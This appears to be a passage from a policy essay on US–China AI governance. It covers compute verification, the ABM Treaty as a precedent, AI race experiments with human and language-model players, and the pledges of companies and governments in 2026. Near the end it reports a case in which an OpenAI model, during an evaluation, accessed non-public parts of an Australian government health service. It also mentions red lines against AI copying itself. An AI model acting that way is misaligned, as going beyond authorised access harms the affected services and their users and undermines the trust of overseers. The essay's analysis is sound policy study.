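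Progress in algorithms also makes hidden chips more dangerous. Barnett reports estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At those rates, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in seven months to two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can also improve a finished model with additional training that typically takes less than 1% of the original computing power, so a limit on training runs may miss important gains.

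Researchers are easier to monitor than ideas. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of researchers matter, and lists 28 ways to check on research, from rewards for whistleblowers to resident auditors. He guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but he calls that figure speculative and is uncertain whether governments could verify such a ban. If AI systems take over the research, a secret project will need few people who might reveal it, which will make the best method of detection much less useful.

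**Internal use** is the hardest to check. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can't prove it has deleted every copy. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem, since training itself leaves copies on many machines. Inspectors would have to watch almost every chip that could run the model. A promise not to train a system is therefore much easier to verify than a promise not to use one, so an agreement would ideally come before the system exists.

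That conflicts with Drexler's plan for a late pivot, in which rivals compete until the danger is obvious. Drexler expects better ways of checking to arrive early in the transition, while Barnett warns that governments may lose their ability to restrain AI unless they act soon. Both could be right, because AI may make it much easier to prove what a declared data centre is doing, while better algorithms make an undeclared one smaller and harder to find. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, so they have a reason to stress urgency, though no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard their own treaty would be to verify.

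### Showing only what the check requires

Structured transparency is meant to avoid the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. For AI, it might let inspectors learn whether a data centre has carried out a banned training run, and little else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. A data centre keeps a sealed log of everything its chips do. Meters that both sides have examined measure the centre's electricity use, which gives an estimate of how much computing took place. Inspectors then pick pieces of the log at random and rerun them on a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors learn only whether the results match. If the logged work accounts for nearly all of the computing, too little was left over for a secret training run. If 1% of the log is false, inspectors who check 300 random pieces have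 a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart call a computing site that both governments trust "a tall order", since each would fear that the other had tampered with it. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking, so that if one fails, the others can still work. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these three until engineers have done much more work. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying, which governments could begin with little preparation. If each of these had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others, together they would have an 88% chance. The real figure is probably lower, because a small and loyal team could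 evade all three at once.

Drexler, who thinks that some uncertainty keeps states cautious, calls the other side of structured transparency "tailored opacity".

### Pressing a rival to cooperate

Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that if one side understands the situation long before the other, it should apply pressure. Coercion normally forces a rival to give something up, but Drexler wants to use it to push a rival into an arrangement that benefits both sides, when ignorance, institutional habit or distrust holds the rival back. He expects some officials on the other side to want this arrangement too, so he advises against a public confrontation that would unite their government against it.

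Drexler borrows a distinction between threats and warnings from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish that may hurt the state that carries it out, so the other side may not believe it. A warning describes what will happen, or what a state will do in its own interest, if events take a certain course. "We will defend ourselves if you invade" is a warning. "We will launch a nuclear strike if you attack our ally" is a threat, because the state might prefer to back down when the time comes. Drexler prefers warnings because he considers them more credible and less provocative.

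The earlier example shows why this could work. The American government, which puts *q* at 30%, tells the Chinese government, which puts it at 5%, that the United States will race if China does. This is a warning, since the United States would do better to race once China was racing, whereas a promise to bomb Chinese data centres would be a threat. If China believes that the United States can quickly detect any Chinese racing, it should pause, even though it still thinks the danger is small.

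The warning loses credibility if a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely. If joining the race raised the risk from 30% to more than about 38%, the United States would do better to pause even while China raced, and China might guess this. A government's fear of AI may therefore make its warning less credible.

Drexler also argues that if a rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses it, the refusal signals possible hostile intent, and stronger military preparations are a natural response. This is the most dangerous part of his proposal, because a government may refuse out of fear that inspections would expose its data centres to theft or attack. Iraq refused for a similar reason, and the United States took the refusal as a sign of hostile intent, as Drexler recommends.

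## How a correct account reaches the people who decide

The two governments in those examples already had an estimate of *q*. Real leaders get their estimates from advisers, who get them from analysts, and an analyst can be right for years before anyone in power listens.

### Drexler's plan

In his 2018 talk, Drexler proposed a way to prepare for when they do. Policy circles won't discuss the technologies he considers realistic, so he would start with milder, "plausible" versions. For example, officials who dismiss factories limited only by the laws of physics may already worry about automation and jobs, and those who won't discuss energy on the scale of the solar system may discuss very cheap solar power. Drexler thinks that if the mild version presents the same opportunities and risks as the full one, it will lead to the same policies.

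Experts from rival countries would work out these policies in "track two" talks, where nobody speaks for a government. They would draft agreements that both the American military and the Chinese Communist Party could accept, and officials would keep the drafts as contingency plans. If events discredited the existing policy, leaders would then have an alternative ready. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler adds that such planning need not provoke opposition, because nobody has to change course yet.

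But the mild version may not lead to the same policy. Drexler's case against grabbing most of the wealth is strong if resources grow a thousandfold, but weak if they grow by half. An analyst who plays down the abundance so that people will listen therefore weakens the argument for cooperating.

Events that discredit one policy don't determine which policy replaces it, either. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a March 2026 White House framework that refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". By then officials were taking advanced AI seriously, but supporters of a race had a plan ready too.

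### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best historical test of such a plan is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay almost undefended against each other's missiles.

The reasoning behind it came from American strategists, who worried in the 1950s that in a crisis one side might strike first because it expected the other to. They recommended putting missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so that each side could always retaliate and neither would gain by striking first. They called this condition strategic stability. Missile defences seemed to threaten it, because a country facing them would build more missiles to get through, and its rival would then want more defences.

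American and Soviet scientists had been meeting quietly at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that in 1964 the Americans argued that missile defences would not stop a determined attacker and would feed the arms race, and proposed a treaty. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government. *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a 1980s letter in which Soviet scientists gave a similar account. All of these accounts come from scientists, who may overrate the influence of scientists.

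Officials were making the same case. In January 1964 William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Foster suggested that both countries give up large missile defences, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion, or about a third of a year's American defence budget. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow. PIR Center (2024), which quotes Dobrynin's account of the lunch, sums up the Soviet view at the time as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

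Early in 1967 British ministers put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. He replied that he fully understood the technicalities and the cost, according to a British record in the National Security Archive (1967). So he had already heard the argument when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained it to him over lunch that June, at the summit with President Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey.

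McNamara later recalled that Kosygin turned red and pounded the table, but a photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) calls him "bemused". Read's official summary, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, reports him saying he "did not quite agree". Kosygin blamed offensive weapons for the tension and said he would agree if the talks covered both offensive and defensive weapons. McNamara said they would. Kosygin also objected to a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, which he thought was a commercial way to look at the problem. He saw little hope of progress while the Vietnam War continued.

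That August, Dobrynin told an American official that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately, not in front of so many people. Another document in the National Security Archive (1967) records that he also hinted at a long debate inside the Soviet government. Opponents of an agreement raised technical objections that a physicist of Artsimovich's rank could answer and a diplomat could not, which may be why the scientists' meetings mattered.

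Moscow agreed to talks in 1968, and they opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In April 1970 the Americans proposed limiting each side to one or two defensive sites, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in May 1972.

### Why the two sides signed

On one reading, the Americans taught the Soviets a theory about nuclear weapons. American strategists formed what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share a theory and bring it into government. Their ideas shaped what American leaders expected of nuclear weapons, spread to the Soviet Union, and ended up in the treaty.

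The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union's situation changed. In 1967 it had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and a limit would have made its inferiority permanent. By 1970 it had caught up in land-based missiles. Its missile defences were also disappointing. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reproduces a 1970 CIA memorandum which says that the Soviets had cut back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they saw that a determined attack could overwhelm the system. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* notes that some analysts credit Congress, whose funding for an American missile defence system gave the Soviets something to bargain for.

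Parity explains the treaty's timing well, but it doesn't explain why the treaty limited defences. A government that still believed defence was moral could have frozen its missiles and kept building missile defences. The scientists' arguments explain the limits, although Soviet engineers could have learned from their own work that the defences would fail. Most likely, ideas shaped the treaty's content, while parity and cost determined when Moscow would sign it.

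Several of the Americans responsible for the treaty did not accept the theory. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted 12 missile defence sites. But the Senate approved the first phase only when the vice president broke a tie, and Laird concluded that Congress would pay for just two. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018), Laird then supported a strict treaty to hold the Soviets to the same number. When he later thought Congress might pay for four, his department demanded four for the United States and one for the Soviet Union.

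The State Department and the arms control agency wanted the treaty for stability, while Laird wanted it to restrain the Soviets until American technology and politics improved. Maurer calls the compromise partly a "creative misunderstanding". The compromise suggests that an accurate account can shape policy without persuading everyone, if it produces a proposal that people who reject the account can support for their own reasons.

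Such agreements may not last. Laird's side made sure that the treaty allowed continued research and gave each country a right to withdraw, which the United States used in 2002. The treaty also didn't end the arms race, since both countries kept improving their missiles. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the search for stability can't fully explain the arms control of that period, because the superpowers also wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries and preserve their own dominance. The United States and China might find a similar interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from everyone else.

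### Talks and shared tests

American and Chinese scientists now hold similar meetings about AI. At one in Beijing in March 2024, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The participants included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Their statement cited the Cold War as a precedent for such cooperation. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had also met Chinese experts, privately, in Geneva in 2023.

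These meetings show that experts on both sides can agree on a text. The evidence that they influence governments is much weaker. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began discussing military AI in 2019, and in November 2024 the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts may have helped, but neither government had to give up much to make the promise.

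Shared measurements would give such meetings a better factual basis. The first full International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, appeared in January 2025 with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China. It gave both governments the same summary of published research, but it involved no model testing. Only the United States and Britain took part in the joint tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

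In the 1960s, Soviet physicists didn't have to take the Americans' word about missile defence, because they could do the calculations themselves. A closer parallel would be a test that American and Chinese researchers designed together and each side ran on its own models.

### Exercises for officials

An exercise can make the danger more vivid than a report does, because the players make the decisions and see the results. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about future AI, players act as governments and AI companies and choose what to develop and whether to cooperate. In 2024 its organisers reported that, in 43 games over four years, races made the simulated world less stable and players often reached international agreements that proved hard to keep. The organisers thought that players came away with a better grasp of the problem, but this was their own impression, and it doesn't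 show what players did back at work.

Proud Prophet, a secret American war game that Thomas Schelling designed in 1983, is the best-known exercise said to have changed policy. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took part, and the players used real war plans. The game ended in a nuclear exchange that killed about half a billion people. The strategist Paul Bracken later wrote that officials dropped several ideas about fighting a limited nuclear war after the game. Much of the record is still secret, so it is hard to check how much the game contributed.

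AI exercises have a weakness that Proud Prophet mostly avoided. Everyone in 1983 knew roughly what a nuclear weapon would do to a city, but the designer of an AI game has to decide how likely loss of control is. A sceptical official can blame a disastrous ending on the designer's assumptions. Letting each player set *q* before the game, then replaying it with a different value, would help.

### AI as an adviser

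Drexler expects AI to speed up the process. He thinks it could compare more strategies than human analysts can, help rivals find common interests, and work through agreements too complex for unaided negotiators. He argues that the systems would not have to be impartial, because several with different biases could check each other.

AI is already good at forecasting. Ferguson writes that Mantic's system now seems to match the best human forecasters, and that the makers of AIA Forecaster report the same of theirs. But these records come from questions whose answers are soon known, and no event will show whether *q* was 10% or 30%. Decision-makers may also ignore good forecasts. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about ten years and then closed it.

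Some evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. In a 2024 study by Google DeepMind, more than 5,000 people in Britain took part in small-group discussions of political questions. They preferred a language model's statement of the group's view to one written by a human mediator 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the discussions put nobody's job or country at risk. Governments would also have to trust an AI mediator, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt an American model.

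### Why people resist the account

People can read the same evidence and still reach the conclusion that suits them. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and her colleagues gave pairs of people identical papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and the other the defendant. Each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to settle. When people knew their side before reading, their guesses differed by about $18,600 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the difference was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle.

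Everyone in the AI race already knows which side they are on. An executive whose company has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing has a strong reason to find the evidence for a high *q* unconvincing. A safety researcher whose career depends on the danger has the opposite bias. Babcock's team later found that asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Officials with careers at stake may be more stubborn, but this would be easy to try in an exercise or an expert dialogue.

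Officials also have reason to distrust the companies that know most about AI. Ferguson reports that in May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. A Chinese official who then reads the company's warnings about AI could suspect that they are meant to slow China down. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could secure their software. Ferguson calls the project a threat to the company's rivals disguised as a precaution.

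Outside scientists may be less independent than they look. In a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, the historian Benjamin Wilson says the scientists who promoted strategic stability represented powerful institutions, including weapons contractors, always recommended more research on better weapons, and dismissed disarmament as utopian. He suspects Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential experts of this kind.

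His findings suggest what to look for in the advice of interested experts, though they don't show that the scientists were wrong about missile defence. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, connects the book with today's warnings about AI and highlights Wilson's phrase for the Cold War pattern, "development without deployment". The ABM Treaty, for example, limited what each side could deploy but let research continue. A similar AI agreement would stop companies from releasing dangerous models but let them build and use such models internally, where inspectors would have the most trouble checking.

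Leaders also have their own interests. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI rules, raised more than $125 million in a year, Ferguson reports. In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order under which companies could submit advanced models for government review before release. After his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, Trump postponed the order and said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. In June he signed a weaker version.

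Domestic politics can also push towards restraint. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76% of Americans thought AI needed regulation, and he reports that in 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion. In 1969 Congress's reluctance to pay for missile defences led Laird to want a limit on Soviet ones. If voters prevented American companies from building enough data centres, officials who wanted to beat China would have a similar reason to seek a limit on Chinese ones, even if they didn't believe AI was especially dangerous.

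### How long it takes

The ABM Treaty came five years after Glassboro and eight years after Foster's lunch with Dobrynin. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would double almost 17 times in five years, about a 100,000-fold increase. Even if progress slowed a great deal, AI would be a different technology by the end of negotiations that took that long.

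The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, is a more hopeful precedent. Cameron writes that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 convinced Khrushchev that his policy of confrontation had exhausted itself. The treaty followed in less than ten months. This sequence is close to what Drexler hopes for, because negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 and needed less than two weeks in Moscow to finish it. They left out underground tests, which would have been the hardest to check without inspectors. McNamara told the Senate that the treaty might increase American superiority, since the United States was better at testing underground.

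At the current pace, AI's time horizon would still grow nearly sevenfold in ten months. The test ban was also quick partly because the governments' own negotiators had worked on it for years before the crisis. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty on superintelligence, but in June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing.

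## Whether people who know the risk act on it

The last step in the argument is that people who understand the risk will act on it. Someone who has read an accurate account, believes it and could slow down may still keep racing. Experiments can test this more cleanly than history can, because the experimenter sets the level of danger and tells the players exactly what it is.

### A race with a known risk

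Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and gave each a company to run. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid slightly more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

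A player who won the race could still lose all their earnings from it in a setback. Someone who had chosen unsafe every time faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and someone who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Players had to pass a test on the rules, and the screen showed them their current risk in every round.

The main analysis covers 338 people. The third column below shows the maximum risk multiplied by the share of unsafe choices, and the last two show average earnings in units.

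| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Resulting risk for a winner | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 6% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% | 59 | 7 |

Players made unsafe choices as often at 90% as at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would take more care at 90%. At 90%, the players therefore accepted a risk of about a half instead of a third.

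Game theory suggests that a risk of 90% rather than 60% should have made restraint far easier, but the higher risk had no visible effect. If players could only choose between always safe and always unsafe, the race would be a stag hunt at both risk levels. With the paper's payoffs, a player should choose safe only if at least 68% sure that the rival will too when the risk is 60%, but needs to be only 3% sure when it is 90%.

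But the players had more options than that, and some unsafe play made sense. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose safe, a single unsafe choice would win the prize at a risk of only 10%, even when the maximum risk was 90%, and would raise expected earnings from 59 to about 99. The rival then has a reason to do the same, and in Polborn's model small steps like these lead to a large danger.

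People did choose unsafe more often when the maximum was 10% than when it was 60%, but this comparison is less reliable. The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results surprised them. In that group, 69% of people were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex, the effect of the stated risk was no longer statistically clear.

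The rival's last move predicted choices better than the risk did. Someone who would otherwise choose the unsafe option half the time would choose it about 70% of the time after the rival had chosen it. The researchers found this by exploring the data, not by testing a prediction, and part of the effect may only reflect some pairs being more reckless than others. In an analysis that allowed for such differences, the comparable effect fell by more than half and was only borderline significant.

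The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, players who were behind chose unsafe more often than those who were ahead. But among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, those who were ahead took slightly more risks.

The experiment also differs from an AI race in how much harm a disaster does. The setback hit only the winner, who ended up with nothing, while a loser kept a few units from the individual rounds. A disaster was therefore hardly worse than losing. In the terms of the earlier models, *D* was close to zero. The result is good evidence that people will gamble a prize to avoid losing it to someone else, but weak evidence of how they would treat a danger much worse than defeat.

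### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with AI models as the players. Over the first five rounds, humans had chosen the unsafe option 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. The stated risk best predicted the choices of two of the Gemini models, while the rival's last move best predicted those of Claude Sonnet 5 and the humans.

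It is unclear how well these models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 17% of questions that required calculating an expected payoff. When the researchers worked out the immediate consequences of each choice and showed them to the model, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%. The margins of error overlap, so the rise may be due to chance. But a real rise would make sense, because the immediate consequences favour speed and the loss comes at the end.

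A government that used AI models to play its rivals in an exercise could therefore get a cautious or a reckless rival depending on which model it picked.

### Knowing where the danger point is

In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten people decide how much money to give up to keep the group from crossing a danger point, beyond which everyone would suffer a large loss. Groups mostly avoided the danger point when they knew where it lay, but mostly failed when they knew only that it fell within a wide range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference.

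An example shows why. Suppose ten people must give up 150 tokens between them, each token is worth 1, and each person loses 40 if the group falls short. If everyone is giving 15, anyone who holds back one token saves 1 but loses 40, so nobody has a reason to cheat. This game is a stag hunt. Now suppose the number needed could be anything from 101 to 200, with equal probability. Within that range, each extra token lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 4 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gives up the token, which is less than the 1 it is worth to keep. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone stops giving.

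In a second paper, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups nearly always crossed the danger point when the range was wide, and often avoided it when the range was narrow enough. In the example, narrow enough means below 40 tokens, because then another token is worth more than 1 to the person who gives it up. Narrowing the range from 100 tokens to 50 would be real scientific progress, but it would not change anyone's best move.

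This counts against the argument that understanding brings cooperation, because where the danger point lies is what people know least about advanced AI. The surveys cover how likely a catastrophe is, and the formal models mostly cover how bad it would be. Neither identifies which model, or what size of training run, would be impossible to control. A developer who accepts that the danger is real can still think that one more model is probably all right, and can be right about several models before being wrong about one that nobody can control.

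Scientists could try to create a clear line where no natural one exists. The red lines from the 2024 meeting in Beijing, such as the one against AI that copies itself, attempt this. But the line in the experiments worked because crossing it was certain to hurt everyone. If an AI system copied itself and nothing terrible followed, governments would take the next red line less seriously.

Barrett and Dannenberg also let players announce pledges before paying. Groups that didn't know where the danger point lay tended to give less than they had pledged. The public record on AI since 2023 shows a similar gap between pledges and actions.

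### What the companies said and did

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". By the end of the year Anthropic had released Claude 2, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, and Google had released Gemini. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months were up.

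The concern did have some effect. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar ones. But each company wrote its own policy and can rewrite it. As Brundage pointed out, all three also say they may relax their safeguards if others do.

The statements of 2026 were more specific. An open letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures from computer scientists, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter did not commit its signatories to anything, and few of them could decide how fast their employer developed AI. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the call. These four can decide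 how fast their companies develop AI, but none of them promised to slow down.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation requiring leading companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

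At the pace METR measured, the length of task that AI can complete grows by roughly half to three quarters in 60 to 90 days. If one company waited that long alone, rivals only days behind would overtake it long before the wait was over, which explains why Amodei wants a law.

Nothing in the companies' public conduct suggests that they have slowed down since September, and Anthropic released a record-breaking model in November. But companies begin training a model months before they release it, so November's models mostly reflect decisions made before Amodei's call. The models released in 2027 will be a better test of whether the companies have slowed down.

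Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability is still the clearest case of a company acting on a danger. Anthropic gave up sales until it could release a similar model with safeguards, but it could still use the restricted model itself and work on the next one. People would also have blamed Anthropic for any resulting harm, which fits Tan's point about penalties that fall only on the developer.

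### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. His administration calls all AI "super intelligence." Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

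This is more than a statement, because it has deadlines and outsiders can see whether the companies meet them. But the companies will have to hire their auditors before they know the minimum standards, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may train its next model.

The accord is also weak evidence that knowing the danger changes behaviour, because companies that feared a stricter law or wanted to please the president would have signed it too. Most of the companies already had safety teams. A company delaying a profitable model because of an auditor's report would be much better evidence.

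### What Washington and Beijing agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

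In the official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue". More importantly, neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

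A case from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the intrusion by an American company's system was an accident or an attack. EconoTimes (2026) recounts the case in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* and cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared rule for when to give notice or how to respond.

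Besides preventing misunderstandings, a working channel could let each government report cases in which its own companies lost control of a model. Both governments would then learn about *q* from the same events, which would come close to common knowledge. But each report would also reveal what a government's companies can build and how badly they guard it, so both governments have reason to report as little as possible.

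American officials set limits on the dialogue from the start. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

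Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more ambitious. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. The Chinese government's public summary mentioned neither subject.

### What the November talks produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

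The promise goes further than the one the two countries' presidents made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is a spoken promise, and the public knows of it mainly from one side's account. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the promise would work. It also requires little sacrifice. Bessent himself said it had "nothing to do with competition", and he is right, since both countries can keep it while racing at full speed.

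BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent's account doesn't use that phrase, which may only be a grander name for the military promise. But in public, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

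By early December, there was no public sign that the US-China AI dialogue had held another session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI Dialogue: What Should Be Discussed Next", 2026) still described the next session as due that month. In it, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the first agenda item to affect how companies build AI.

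Meanwhile the United States kept trying to hold China back. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quoted analysts who thought the new chip rules would test the improvement in relations.

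The table sorts these steps by what they committed anyone to and what had changed by early December 2026.

| Step | Commitment | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | Safety policies that companies can rewrite |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | None | None visible |
| Amodei's call and his rivals' support, September 2026 | None | None visible so far |
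| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary, with deadlines | First deadline on 31 December |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | To talk and to give warnings, with no public definition of an incident | One session, before the summit |
| Military promise in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken | None announced |

None of these steps legally obliges anyone to develop AI more slowly.

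### Why so little has changed

The companies may not mean what they say. In December Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies design to protect themselves. Parts of the plan fit the charge, because Anthropic can easily afford the risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, while a small competitor might not be able to. A company about to sell shares may also benefit if investors believe its product is extraordinarily powerful.

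A plan meant only to protect Anthropic would have left out the 60 to 90 day wait. The wait would apply when a company built a much stronger model, so it would mostly bind the leaders, and Anthropic was one of them when Amodei proposed it. A newcomer that was still catching up would rarely have to wait. But Amodei may expect Congress to drop the wait and keep the rest of the plan. If that happens, his reaction would reveal a good deal about his motives.

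A simpler explanation is that the companies are in the trap the formal models describe, and keep building while they wait for common rules. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also seemed to pay more attention to their rival than to the risk. But the companies' conduct does not prove that they are sincere, because a company that only wanted good publicity would have behaved the same way.

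This explanation fits the American government less well. It can make American companies slow down together without anyone's permission, and it could have proposed a mutual limit to China in September or November. Trump said he avoided guardrails because he wanted to stay ahead, and he did not say he would accept a limit if Xi did. His preferences look more like those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

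Officials may also have a different danger in mind. Bessent clearly thinks AI can be dangerous, but the danger he described was hackers using Chinese models. Fear of what a rival will do with AI is a reason to race harder, and only people who fear losing control of their own AI have a reason to stop. Polls and open letters that show rising concern about AI often mix the two fears. A government could therefore become much less willing to pause even as it grew much more worried about AI.

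The US government may have restricted China's access to chips because it wants to dominate China, or because it fears a catastrophe, does not trust China to pause, and wants a longer lead so that American companies can take more care. The second explanation would be more convincing if those companies were using the lead to slow down.

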